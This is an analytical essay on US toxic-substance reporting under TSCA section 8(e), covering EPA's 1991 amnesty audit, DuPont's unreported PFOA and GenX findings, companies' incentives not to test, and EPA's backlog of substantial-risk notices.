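A company that had deliberately hidden a study also had a reason to stay out of the program, because the settlement did not cover criminal charges. Companies had five months between the announcement and the final registration deadline to search their files quietly and decide whether to join. Those with the most incriminating memos may have been the least willing to sign. If so, the studies companies submitted are a poor sample of whatever they were hiding.

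Hathaway and colleagues favor a more innocent explanation. They describe the program as a response to the discovery that EPA and industry "had not shared a common understanding" of what companies had to report. The three authors were lawyers at Latham & Watkins writing for people who advise companies, so they were likely to sympathize with companies, but they give some good evidence.

In July 1989 EPA issued answers to common questions about toxicity studies. A group of companies registered for the audit thought these answers raised many new questions, and in December 1991, five months into the audit, they sent EPA a further list of things they did not understand about reporting health effects. EPA replied in April 1992 and sent copies to every participant. These companies had already signed up, knew the penalties and had EPA's new guide, but they still could not always tell which studies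 to submit.

The studies in the $5,000 category were also hardly hidden from EPA, since companies had already mailed them to the agency as voluntary letters. A company may have wanted to share a result without conceding that it showed a substantial risk, or it may have misunderstood which law applied. There is no confirmed count of these submissions.

EPA acknowledged in April 1991 that applying section 8(e) takes scientific judgment. A company could reasonably have been unsure whether to report mild nerve effects in rats at a nearly lethal dose. Disagreement over what had to be reported is a weaker excuse in the plainest cases, such as an unreported study that linked a chemical to cancer in the company's own workers.

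A third possibility is that companies submitted many studies that they did not have to report, because doing so was cheap and safe. Suppose a company was unsure about an animal study from 1981. Submitting it cost $6,000. If the company left it out and EPA later found it and called it reportable, the penalty could be about $2 million under the formula above. A company that cared only about penalties should therefore have submitted the study if it saw even a 1-in-340 chance of that happening. Once the company had reached the cap, submitting another study cost nothing more, so any chance at all was enough reason to submit it.

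EPA saw this danger while the program was still taking shape. In April it wrote that it did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best course, and in June it suspended its contamination guidance partly because of the same worry. Yet EPA left the cap in place, and it made submission more attractive by no longer requiring companies to admit guilt.

Submitting a study had other drawbacks. EPA put the non-confidential parts of notices in public files and indexed the studies in a public database, where customers, unions and plaintiffs' lawyers could find them. Companies also had to summarize the harmful effect for each study. If the average was about 89 studies per company, many participants never reached the cap and paid for every study they sent. Defensive reporting was probably most common among the largest companies.

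Over-reporting mattered because EPA's staff had limited time. In 1994, congressional auditors found that EPA was reviewing the risks of about 100 existing chemicals a year, and spending about 100 staff hours on each. A quick screening takes much less time, but a few thousand unnecessary studies could still delay the important ones, because someone has to read a study to know whether it is important.

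All three explanations are probably true of some studies, but the total doesn't show how many fit each one. To estimate this, toxicologists could randomly sample a few hundred submissions, find out when each company received its study, and judge the study by the guidance that existed at the time. A large share of clear cancer findings from the early 1980s would suggest concealment, or at least serious neglect. If most results were borderline, disagreement or caution would be more likely.

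Whatever the companies' motives were, the late studies show that for 14 years a legal duty backed by large penalties had failed to bring in a great deal of information that companies already had. Even if nine out of ten of the 11,000 studies had been unnecessary to report, the remaining 1,100 would outnumber the 778 notices in EPA's first six volumes.

### Did the amnesty reward delay?

A flat penalty is the same for a short delay as for a long one. A company that had withheld an animal study since early 1977 paid $6,000 for 14 years of delay, a little over a dollar a day. During that time it may have sold the chemical without a warning label while a more honest competitor reported a similar result and lost customers. EPA's 1999 penalty policy says that a penalty should never be smaller than the money a company saved or earned by breaking the rule, but the audit program had no such minimum.

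The program could also be unfair to companies that had come forward too early. A company that had filed an overdue section 8(e) report in January 1991, before the audit began, could not get the fixed price. It was still subject to the ordinary policy, while a competitor that had waited until the autumn paid $6,000. The June change helped companies that had sent their studies under another law or as voluntary letters, but not those that had filed late under the right law.

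The greater worry is that companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to hold on to a doubtful study until it comes. EPA responded that this was a "one-time" program and that the agency would pursue companies that stayed out. Companies that joined faced a similar threat, the full penalty for any studies they omitted.

Both parts of that answer depend on whether companies believed EPA. It had moved the registration deadline twice and extended the audit by a year, which might have led companies to expect further concessions, but it never lowered the prices for studies it had not yet seen. The threat of enforcement was weaker than it looked because EPA would usually need a tip, an inspection or a lawsuit to learn about a study in a company's archive. EPA continued to bring cases, but the one against Elementis concerned a study finished ten years after the audit closed.

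Without the amnesty, though, EPA would probably have collected no penalty on most of the late studies, because it did not know which studies existed. Under the program, participants paid something and EPA got the data. A study of a chemical still in use can protect workers even if it arrives ten years late, whereas a fine for withholding it protects them only by encouraging other companies to report.

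That seems enough to justify making the offer once. The case for the $1 million cap is weaker. The cap limited the bill for companies with very large archives, which may have been necessary to get them to join, but it also removed any reason for them to be selective. EPA could have kept a small charge, say $500, for every study beyond the 167th. A company with 1,000 extra studies would then have owed another $500,000 and had some reason to leave out the irrelevant ones.

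In December 1995, before it had finished counting the settlements, EPA adopted a permanent policy for companies that audit themselves and disclose violations of environmental law. If a company meets nine conditions, EPA can waive all of the penalty that is based on the seriousness of the violation. Under the 1999 penalty policy, a company that doesn't meet those conditions can still get 25 percent off for coming forward, and another 25 percent off if it does so within 30 days of having reason to believe it broke the rules. The 1991 offer was the only one of its kind, but EPA continued to reduce penalties for companies that reported their own violations. The later discounts give a company that finds an old study a reason to report it within a month, while the flat penalty in 1991 gave it no reason to hurry until the program was about to close.

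## DuPont's unreported PFOA findings and the incentive not to test

DuPont joined the 1991 audit and settled with EPA in October 1996 without turning in a one-page record from 1981 about the blood of pregnant workers at one of its plants. EPA learned of the record in March 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company. The agency later brought an administrative case against DuPont over this and other findings, and the two sides settled in 2005.

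### What DuPont found

DuPont had used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, also called C8) since 1951 to make Teflon and related products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA leaves the body slowly, with a half-life in people of more than four years, according to the agency's memorandum explaining the settlement (posted online by EPA 2013).

*TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements* (Malinowski, 2003), a letter from a DuPont lawyer to EPA, gives the company's account of the 1981 record. That March, 3M, which made PFOA and sold it to DuPont, told DuPont and EPA that the chemical seemed to have damaged the eyes of fetal rats. DuPont temporarily moved women who might become pregnant to jobs with less exposure and offered employees blood tests. Eight of the women who volunteered were pregnant or had recently given birth. DuPont's staff recorded their PFOA levels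 and their children's health in a half-page table. One baby had a nostril and eye defect, and another child had an unconfirmed defect of the eye and tear duct. Blood from one newborn's umbilical cord contained PFOA. While preparing its 2003 reply, DuPont found that a second cord sample had also contained it.

EPA regarded the cord blood finding as the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus in people. Before that, only animal data had shown this transfer. EPA dated DuPont's failure to report the finding from June 15, 1981.

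DuPont also tested tap water near the plant, and in the mid-1980s it found roughly 1 to 2 parts per billion of PFOA in the water of two communities. According to EPA's memorandum, the company understood in 1987 that water in nearby homes exceeded its own community exposure guideline of 1 part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991.

In May 1997 EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous-waste permit. DuPont replied a month later and left out the 1981 blood results.

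### How the documents reached EPA

The lawyer Robert Bilott represented people in Ohio and West Virginia in a class action over PFOA in their drinking water. DuPont had to give him internal documents for the lawsuit, and he sent copies to EPA on March 6, 2001.

EPA did not file its complaint until July 8, 2004, more than three years later. By then the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, had petitioned the agency to investigate, accusing DuPont of breaking federal law for 22 years (EWG, 2003). When EPA (2004) announced the complaint, it acknowledged that the information had come from an attorney in the class action.

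The complaint did not immediately change DuPont's behavior. A few weeks after EPA filed it, the company received blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, while the average American had about 5. DuPont missed the 30-day deadline for reporting the results, and Bilott sent them to EPA in mid-September.

During settlement talks that winter, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of them, but it found three 1997 studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals, and it thought DuPont should have reported those studies.

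### DuPont's defense

DuPont maintained that it had met its obligations. Its argument was fairly strong on the birth defects. The company had not designed a study, and it had drawn the mothers' blood months or years after the births. One of the two mothers had worked in the PFOA area for only a month before her pregnancy. Malinowski also cited EPA's 1978 position that a single human case is reportable only if the evidence strongly implicates a chemical. But EPA's charge concerned the passage of PFOA across the placenta, not the hiding of birth defects.

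Malinowski replied that toxicologists expect chemicals to cross the placenta and design their animal tests on that assumption. The cord blood contained less PFOA than the mothers' blood, so the chemical was not building up in the fetus. DuPont also argued that the result merely confirmed animal data. Elementis won its appeal in 2015 by making the similar argument that EPA already knew of the hazard.

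The timing of the evidence weakens this defense. EPA had asked DuPont for "the contemporaneous logic" of its decision not to report. The letter relies heavily on full-scale studies in rats and rabbits that found no birth defects, and on later reviews that attributed the rats' eye damage to how the laboratory had cut the tissue. But the reports of the rat and rabbit studies date from December 1981 and February 1982. When DuPont learned of the cord blood in June 1981, the latest animal evidence pointed toward harm, and the company had taken it seriously enough to move women out of their jobs.

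DuPont pointed out that every water sample was far below 150 parts per billion, a screening level set in 2002 by a West Virginia panel that included EPA toxicologists. DuPont's *10-K* for 2004, its annual report to investors, repeats the point. But a level set in 2002 is not evidence of what the company believed in 1987, when it was comparing the water with a guideline 150 times stricter. Such levels can also change a great deal. In 2024 EPA set a national drinking-water limit for PFOA of 4 parts per trillion, one 37,500th of the level DuPont had cited.

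DuPont's other two arguments about the water were stronger. It had mentioned PFOA in local water in filings to EPA's regional office under other laws, including a 1990 letter about the public wells at Lubeck, West Virginia. And from 1991 to 2003 EPA had suspended its guidance on reporting contamination, so DuPont could argue that nobody had told it what to report.

### The penalty and the sales

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on a study of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA and on a science program for local schools. EPA (2005) called the payment the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The most any company had previously paid under section 8(e) was $1 million, the cap in the 1991 audit. DuPont told the trade magazine ENR that the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability."

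EPA could in theory have sought a much larger penalty. The maximum for the 1981 blood data alone was $183,837,500, the daily maximum applied over 7,204 days. EPA's staff gave two main reasons for settling. No administrative judge had ever imposed the daily maximum for a section 8(e) violation, and without it EPA's penalty policy would have reduced the figure to about $6.1 million. A judge might also have counted only the last five years before the complaint, which would have left at most $16.6 million.

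The 1991 audit weakened EPA's drinking-water charge. DuPont argued that EPA had waived enforcement on contamination data as part of the audit. The administrative judge had to read the audit agreement together with its amendments, and wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of them. EPA conceded that it might have recovered nothing on this charge.

At the ordinary rates in EPA's penalty policy, the penalties for the four charges in the agency's complaints totaled about $7.5 million, and DuPont settled those charges for $10 million. It paid only $250,000 in cash for four later charges, although the penalties for the three involving rat studies totaled about $4.5 million under the policy.

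The penalty was small compared with DuPont's business in these products. *The Shareholder's Right to Know More* (Lewis 2005), a report for union-led shareholders critical of DuPont, cites a JP Morgan estimate that PFOA-related product lines brought in $1.23 billion in sales and $100 million in profit in 2003. On those figures, the cash penalty equaled about three days of sales or five weeks of profit. It comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that DuPont failed to report.

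These comparisons don't measure what DuPont gained by keeping quiet, because an earlier report might not have stopped it from using PFOA. EPA's staff used the agency's standard method for late reports and judged that the economic benefit was much less than the penalty. That method seems to leave out what a company gains by avoiding a reaction from regulators, customers and neighbors. According to Lewis, the neighbors' class action was to cost DuPont $108 million initially, more than ten times the penalty.

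EPA's memorandum also gives some evidence of deterrence. Between the July 2004 complaint and the settlement, the agency saw a significant increase in substantial-risk notices and voluntary letters from industry. DuPont also went back through its own files and, starting in July 2006, sent EPA 176 submissions on rats that had inhaled aerosols or particles. EPA decided that 57 of these studies met the test for reporting, according to a copy of the agency's case record in AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*.

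### Who finds an unreported study

EPA found the 1981 record because the residents were suing over their water, and their lawyer could demand documents that EPA did not know existed. *DuPont, Now in the Frying Pan* (Cortese, 2004), a New York Times article, describes internal memos from 2000, including one in which a company lawyer wrote, "Our story is not a good one." West Virginia's highest court unsealed the memos over DuPont's objections.

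But residents can't sue over a chemical they have never heard of. Robert Griffin, who managed the water supply at Little Hocking, Ohio, across the river from the plant, told Cortese that his community had been exposed since at least 1984 and "could have dealt with it back then." Even a successful lawsuit may leave regulators uninformed. Wagner lists out-of-court settlements and nondisclosure contracts among the legal arrangements that help companies conceal information.

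In 3M's case, the company itself agreed with EPA to audit 28 business units and facilities and disclose what it found, with some penalties fixed in advance. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) records that 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. It paid $1,521,481 for 244 violations, which EPA said included late substantial-risk reports. That is about $6,200 per violation, close to the 1991 price of an animal study, although many of the violations concerned rules other than substantial-risk reporting.

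The electronics company Hewlett-Packard agreed to a similar audit after EPA charged it in 1998 with a paperwork violation, failing to give notice of a new chemical. The settlement covered the company's other facilities and capped additional penalties at $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports, which gave EPA health data it had not been looking for. In *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, EPA estimated that each report would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

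The law firm Kasowitz Benson Torres attempted private enforcement of the reporting rule under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It accused BASF, Bayer, Dow and Huntsman of withholding substantial-risk information about isocyanates, reactive chemicals used in polyurethane foam and coatings. The firm argued that the companies had avoided paying the government the penalties they owed for not reporting. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that a penalty under the Toxic Substances Control Act is not an "obligation" under the False Claims Act until the government has assessed it. The courts never decided whether the companies had withheld anything.

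Outsiders with evidence can still send it to EPA, as Bilott did, but after this ruling they cannot expect a share of the penalty through the False Claims Act. The people who look for such evidence will therefore mainly be those with another reason to, such as lawyers for injured clients.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

DuPont withheld its PFOA findings for almost twenty years, but it had at least tested the blood and the water. A company that never tests has no findings to withhold, and Wagner argues in four steps that environmental law rewards companies for not testing.

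First, a harmful result is expensive. Regulators may restrict the product, customers may leave, and injured people may use the study in court.

Second, a company usually loses little by not knowing whether its chemical is dangerous. EPA has to show that a chemical is dangerous before restricting it, and often can't without data. Similarly, a worker with cancer may be unable to prove that a chemical caused it if nobody has studied that chemical.

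Third, the company gains little from a reassuring result. It pays for the study, but once the study is public, it also helps competitors who sell the same chemical and paid nothing.

Fourth, most of these laws do not require a company to test whether its product is harmful. If the first three steps are right, a company that cares only about money will often choose not to test. A duty to report bad results makes this worse, because any test could produce a result that the company has to make public.

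This example uses invented numbers to show how the incentives work. A company sells a chemical that has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and a test that would settle the question costs $1 million. If the test shows harm and the company reports it, lost sales, lawsuits and restrictions will cost it $30 million.

If the company doesn't test a harmful chemical, there is a 15 percent chance that somebody else will discover the harm. The company then loses $60 million, because more people have been exposed. If it tests and hides a bad result, the chance of discovery rises to 30 percent because there are documents to find, and if it is caught it must pay a penalty on top of the $60 million.

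| Choice | Expected cost with a $10 million penalty | Expected cost with a $100 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report | $7.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Test and hide a bad result | $5.2 million | $10.6 million |
| Do not test | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

With the smaller penalty, a company that has tested does better by hiding a bad result. Any penalty above $40 million makes reporting the cheaper choice. But no penalty for hiding results affects the company that never tests, which has the lowest expected cost in both columns. To change its decision, a regulator would have to order the test, make discovery by others much more likely, or make bad news less costly. (Lawmakers face the same choice with AI developers, whom they can require to test as well as to report.)

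### When penalties discourage searching

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies that audit themselves for pollution. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors investigated its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapor. Coors disclosed the problem, which the state would never have discovered on its own, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

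Penalties discourage companies from looking for problems when looking makes punishment more likely. An audit creates files that a court can demand and gives employees knowledge they can testify about. The effect is strongest where the regulator probably would not have found the problem on its own. In earlier theoretical work, Pfaff and Sanchirico concluded that ordinary fines give companies enough reason to fix the violations they know about but not the right incentive to look for others. One of their solutions is to lower the fine to the extent that the company's own audit helped the regulator.

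EPA's 1995 policy of reducing penalties for companies that audit themselves partly offsets the incentive not to test, but its results were modest. Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations companies disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those EPA found through normal enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of those EPA found. In one batch of 600 disclosed violations that EPA had publicized, 511 were a telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

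A reporting violation can be serious, as DuPont's was, so the economists also compared the fines EPA proposed before any discount. These too suggested that the self-disclosed violations were less serious. The comparison can't show whether companies failed to look for serious violations or found them and didn't report them. EPA's policy also excluded violations that had caused serious harm, so some companies had nothing to gain from disclosing them.

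Lower penalties would do even less to encourage toxicity tests. Coors was breaking the law whether or not it looked for violations, so a discount on the fine gave companies like it a reason to look. A company with an untested chemical has not violated section 8(e), and if it tests and reports on time, it owes no penalty. It fears how customers, courts and regulators would react to the results, and a discount from EPA's enforcement office would not change that.

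### Untested chemicals and the cost of ordering tests

In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for the U.S. Congress, examined how much EPA knew about chemicals on the market. Of the roughly 72,000 chemicals on EPA's list, 62,000 were already on the market when the agency began reviewing new ones in 1979. EPA had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of these, or 2 percent. It considered more than 16,000 to be a possible concern because of their structure and the amounts companies made.

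EPA could require testing by rule only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it was substantial. The agency therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require more. It estimated that one such rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost between $68,500 and $234,000.

The auditors' findings support Wagner's view that companies had little to lose by staying ignorant, but they complicate the first step of her argument. In almost 18 years, EPA had used TSCA to restrict only nine chemicals, five of them existing ones, so a company with a bad test result had little reason to fear a ban under that law. Lawsuits, lost customers and rules under other laws were probably the larger worry, and the class action against DuPont is consistent with this.

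Since Congress amended TSCA in 2016, EPA can order a company to run tests without first writing a rule, including when it needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. For those reviews, it no longer has to show beforehand that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also decide whether a new chemical is likely to pose an unreasonable risk before a company can start making it, and it must evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. The 1994 figures therefore no longer reflect EPA's powers. Companies still have no general duty to test every chemical they sell, so EPA has to decide which ones to ask about.

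### Why companies test anyway

EPA receives several hundred substantial-risk notices a year. It would receive almost none if Wagner's argument fully explained how companies behave, so some companies clearly do look for hazards.

One reason companies still test is that others demand the data. A large customer may refuse to buy an untested ingredient, and an employer may need to know what level of exposure is safe for its workers. Foreign regulators can require tests that US law does not. By 1993 the European Union required testing of new chemicals, and a US company that ran those tests to sell in Europe would have had to report a bad result to EPA as well. In the invented example above, testing becomes the cheaper choice if a clean result brings in more than $6.5 million in extra business.

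Companies also test together, which spreads the cost. In its 2004 annual report, DuPont estimated that it had spent $2.5 million since 2001 on a voluntary program to test chemicals made or imported in large volumes. It estimated that the whole industry had spent $250 million since 2000. That is a substantial sum for a voluntary effort, though EPA's power to order tests may have encouraged companies to volunteer.

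A bad result can also be useful to the company that gets it. DuPont acted early on a preliminary result when it moved women away from PFOA in 1981, and some companies have told EPA that they changed their practices after a bad result. In the invented example, testing would again be the better choice if an early warning let the company change its product and keep its loss below $4 million. But companies choose which changes to tell EPA about, so nobody knows how often a bad result leads to one.

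These reasons apply mostly to large companies with demanding customers and sales abroad. They are weaker for a small manufacturer whose chemical is a minor ingredient in another company's product. Even a company with its own toxicologists can stop investigating before it reaches an unwelcome answer. According to Lewis, DuPont's own studies found unusually high rates of leukemia and some heart and artery diseases among workers at Washington Works, but the company reportedly did not collect the data needed to tell whether PFOA was responsible.

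## The GenX notices and EPA's review backlog

DuPont filed 16 substantial-risk notices with EPA about GenX, the chemical it developed to replace PFOA, between April 2006 and January 2013, according to Truthout's *New Teflon Toxin Causes Cancer in Lab Animals*, a reprint of an investigation by The Intercept. The animal studies in these notices found cancer and reproductive problems. EPA published its toxicity assessment of GenX in October 2021, almost nine years after the last notice, when the chemical had already been in North Carolina's drinking water for years.

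After receiving a notice, EPA still has to screen it, route it to the staff who need it, assess the chemical on all the evidence and decide whether to act. With GenX, EPA ordered tests early, but its main failures were in routing the notices and assessing the chemical.

### What EPA knew about GenX

GenX is the trade name of a process for making nonstick plastics without PFOA, but people also use the name for the two main chemicals in the process, an acid and its ammonium salt. In 2008, DuPont applied to make both. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) describes the animal studies that came with the application. In one, 4 of 10 male mice on the middle dose had dying liver cells after 28 days, compared with none of the untreated mice.

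EPA's reviewers accepted the studies and wanted more data. In 2009 the agency and DuPont signed a consent order, an agreement that lets a company make a new chemical under set conditions while it collects data. DuPont had to run further animal tests and keep 99 percent of the GenX chemicals out of its wastewater and air emissions. DuPont's 2010 study in mice found liver damage, and its two-year study in rats, dated 2013, found tumors of the liver and pancreas.

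According to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*, the 2021 assessment rests largely on DuPont's section 8(e) notices, which EPA appears to have been unaware of until reporters asked. However, EPA took its safe dose from the 2010 mouse study, which it credits to the consent order. DuPont may also have submitted the same results as a notice, so both accounts of the data could be right. EPA as a whole can't have been unaware of the hazard, because its new-chemicals office had ordered the tests. The problem was that other parts of the agency did not know what that office knew.

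### GenX in the Cape Fear River

DuPont's Fayetteville Works plant stands on the Cape Fear River, upstream of Wilmington. In the summer of 2012, two EPA scientists, Mark Strynar and Andrew Lindstrom, sampled the river to find out what had replaced PFOA. The Intercept's *A Chemical Shell Game* (2016) describes how ten scientists from five institutions spent more than a year working out the structures of 12 compounds from the river, including GenX.

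Some of their colleagues at EPA could have told them the chemical's structure. DuPont had claimed its identity as a trade secret but had dropped the claim by 2011, though nobody announced this. Meanwhile, Zhanyun Wang, a doctoral student in Europe, found the formula on the second page of a DuPont brochure.

In the second half of 2013, researchers sampled three drinking-water plants in the river's watershed. The treated water at one plant averaged 0.631 micrograms of GenX per liter, and tests in 2014 showed that the plant's treatment removed very little of the chemical. A 70-kilogram adult drinking two liters of that water a day would have taken in about 0.018 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, six times the daily dose that EPA set in 2021 as safe over a lifetime.

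The local press first reported the story in June 2017. A month later, North Carolina issued a provisional health goal of 0.140 micrograms per liter, less than a quarter of the 2013 average. The state calculated it from DuPont's 2008 and 2010 mouse studies, which EPA already had. EPA's assessment was more thorough, and its safe dose was about 33 times lower than the state's. But a rough figure in 2012 would have given water utilities a reason to test for GenX five years earlier.

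Estimates of how many people were affected differ widely. *Request to Reconsider Denial of Petition to Require Health* (2021), from petitioners who wanted EPA to order health studies, says the contaminated sources served nearly 300,000 people, while The Intercept put the number at more than 1 million. It is also unknown how much harm the water did. Starting in late 2017, researchers tested the blood of 344 Wilmington residents and found no GenX above their reporting limit, but by then the plant was controlling its discharges.

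Chemours, which DuPont split off in 2015 to run this business, maintains in *GenX* that studies show the chemical is safe for its intended use and leaves the body rapidly. If it does leave rapidly, the blood tests could easily have missed earlier exposure. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm arguing the industry's side, asked EPA to correct the 2021 assessment, saying it "significantly overstates" the potential risks to people. This dispute over the safe dose is unrelated to why EPA took so long to propose one.

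### An order the inspectors had never seen

EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) examined how EPA had enforced the 2009 order. It found that EPA first inspected the Fayetteville plant under TSCA on June 28 and 29, 2017, after the press reports. The regional inspectors had not known the order existed until headquarters asked them to inspect the plant. For eight years, EPA had checked compliance only by tracking and reviewing the company's submissions. The chemicals office had also set the 99 percent requirement without consulting the enforcement office, which would have to verify it.

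When EPA sent Chemours a notice of violation in 2019, it did not allege any breach of the order at Fayetteville. Chemours has indicated that GenX chemicals had entered the river for several decades as a by-product of other processes. The 99 percent rule applied only to the new GenX operations, so the company could have obeyed it while the river stayed contaminated. An inspector who had visited in 2010 to check compliance with the order might have noticed that the rule did not cover the by-product discharges.

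The inspector general wanted enforcement staff to approve the terms they would later have to check. EPA at first offered only to consult those staff. In August 2020 the inspector general accepted a stronger plan (O'Donnell, 2020, *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*).

EPA took even longer to assess the data. In January 2021 its web page *GenX Chemicals Studies* still described the agency as "currently analyzing the data" from the tests it had ordered in 2009.

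### Three years without publication

The Intercept reported in November 2021 that EPA had almost stopped publishing substantial-risk notices. The agency posted 481 to ChemView, its public database, in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From January 2019 it posted one, although it received at least 1,240 in that period, including reports of cancer and brain damage.

EPA (2022) explained that a single employee had posted the notices, largely by hand, and had retired in December 2018. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing information about new chemicals, as a former head of EPA had promised a senator. EPA also acknowledged to The Intercept that it had prioritized an online tool that lets companies follow their applications for new chemicals, but denied moving money from posting notices to the tool.

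Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, thought it likely that chemical companies had lobbied the Trump administration to stop publication. Companies had objected to earlier moves to publish chemical names, so they had a motive, but Gartner gave no direct evidence. Neglect seems the better explanation, because the gap lasted another year under President Biden. Still, an employee's retirement explains only why posting stopped, not why EPA chose to leave the position unfilled for three years.

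Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents whistleblowers in government, asked EPA for the missing notices. EPA had not responded two months later, and PEER sued in the first week of January 2022. Kyla Bennett, PEER's science policy director, accused EPA in the group's *EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms* (2022) of treating the chemical industry as its only "customer". EPA resumed publishing the notices on January 25. It had already told The Intercept that it meant to fix the problem, so the suit may only have made it act sooner.

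The public could always request notices from EPA's document center, as the agency pointed out, but this mostly helped people who already suspected that a notice existed. A union looking up a solvent in ChemView would have found no notice and had no reason to request one.

### The "black hole" and the backlog

Two EPA scientists, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told The Intercept that the notices were also hard to find inside the agency. Staff had entered them only in an internal system that was difficult to search, not in the databases risk assessors used most. "Basically, they are just going into a black hole," one of them said. "We don't look at them. We don't evaluate them."

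EPA replied that this was "not a factual representation". It said its staff promptly reviewed every notice to determine the degree of concern, and that assessors routinely used the results. In February 2022 it added that electronic notices were available to cleared staff on arrival, and that initial processing included recording the species, dose and effect. It conceded that the internal system could be cumbersome.

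EPA's defense looked weaker after October 10, 2025, when the agency announced that it had eliminated an "extensive backlog" of notices that had "needed review and routing across the agency" (EPA 2025). A special team had reviewed more than 3,000 notices, flagged 920 as high interest, and sent those to other parts of EPA.

The announcement credited the Trump administration and said the backlog had grown over the previous four years, most of them under President Biden. Part of the backlog was probably older. At the 2022 to 2024 average of 552 notices a year, EPA would have received about 2,200 in four years. Unless filings rose sharply in 2025, the other 800 or so notices in the backlog arrived earlier, and some had probably been waiting since the first Trump administration.

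So the two scientists were largely right about routing. EPA cannot have promptly reviewed every notice in any useful sense if thousands still needed review years later. The agency's statements are easier to believe if "review" meant logging a notice, recording its basic details and perhaps doing some screening.

But the scientists' claim that nobody looked at the notices seems too strong. In March 2021 Chemours submitted a notice reporting GenX in about 80 percent of blood samples from workers at a foreign plant, and EPA used it in its GenX assessment seven months later. Assessors already working on a chemical could evidently find a new notice about it. The notices most likely to be overlooked were those on chemicals that nobody at EPA was studying. Early warnings are most useful for those chemicals because, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Tackles Early Warning Alert System for Hazardous Chemicals*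 (2025) notes, a notice can be the agency's first sign of danger.

A lost notice can also distort decisions about other chemicals. Companies often apply to make a new chemical without having tested it, and EPA then estimates its toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure, sometimes using data from section 8(e) notices. If the assessor never sees the notice on the similar chemical, the new one may look safer than it is. One EPA employee thought there was "a very good chance" that some assessments from those years should have reached different conclusions, but nobody appears to have counted how many.

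EPA now sends weekly automated emails alerting staff to notices that may concern their work. About 65 people across the agency receive alerts, which should help notices reach the right staff. But in its 2026 filing with the White House budget office, EPA again wrote that it reviews all notices "shortly after receipt", without mentioning the backlog it had cleared a few months before.

### Seven hours for each notice

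The same filing shows how little labor EPA plans to spend on this work. The figures are for one year.

| | Companies | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per electronic notice | 50 | 7.1 |
| Cost per electronic notice | $5,081 | about $895 |
| Total hours | 27,608 | 3,963 |
| Total cost | $2.8 million | $499,298 |

A full-time federal employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, so 3,963 hours equals about 1.9 full-time employees. With so few staff, one retirement can stop publication nationwide. EPA's totals include a handful of voluntary letters.

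EPA can reasonably spend a seventh of the time that a company does, because the company has to decide whether its data are reportable, while the EPA screener only has to decide who else should see them. But EPA's 7.1 hours also cover filing, answering questions and checking confidentiality claims. The figure is also an estimate made for a paperwork filing, and the backlog suggests that EPA did not always spend that long.

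At 7.1 hours per notice, the recent rise from 343 to 552 notices a year adds about 1,480 hours of work, or most of another full-time post. At that rate, one person would have needed more than ten years to clear 3,000 old notices. EPA has not said how many people worked on the team or for how long, so it is hard to know whether each notice got seven hours of review or far less.

These hours also exclude assessment. If each of the 920 high-interest notices led to a review of about 100 staff hours, as was usual in the early 1990s, the work would take one person 44 years. Many of the notices surely don't need such a review. EPA warns that they range from full laboratory reports to short memos, often about substances not yet in commercial production. Even so, faster routing could simply move the backlog from the screeners to the assessors.

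### Notices that do not name the chemical

A company can ask EPA to keep parts of a notice from the public as confidential business information, including the chemical's name. When the name is withheld, a reader can learn that a chemical causes tumors in rats but not which chemical it is.

The best figures on confidentiality claims come from a study that EPA commissioned in 1992. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010), a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, summarizes it. More than a quarter of substantial-risk notices contained confidentiality claims, and 80 percent of those hid the chemical's identity, so the public could not see the chemical's name in at least one notice in five. The share of notices with any claim rose from 15–18 percent in 1983–1985 to 48 percent in 1990.

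Many of these claims had little to do with trade secrets. One company hid both its own name and the chemical's because the health effect was "highly unusual" and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern". When EPA challenged a sample of claims in health studies, the companies withdrew or narrowed every one. But each challenge took a lot of staff time, and a company lost nothing by making a bad claim, while EPA employees could face criminal charges for wrongly releasing confidential information.

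Denison contrasts this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory pollution, which drew 23 trade-secret claims on more than 70,000 forms in 1988. Companies had to justify those claims in advance and faced penalties for false ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since the register covers a fixed list of known pollutants and many section 8(e) notices concern products still in development. According to congressional auditors, when EPA invited comments on the 1992 study, one industry commentator objected that naming a new chemical could show competitors where a company's research was heading. Most of the industry commentators still accepted that some companies made improper claims.

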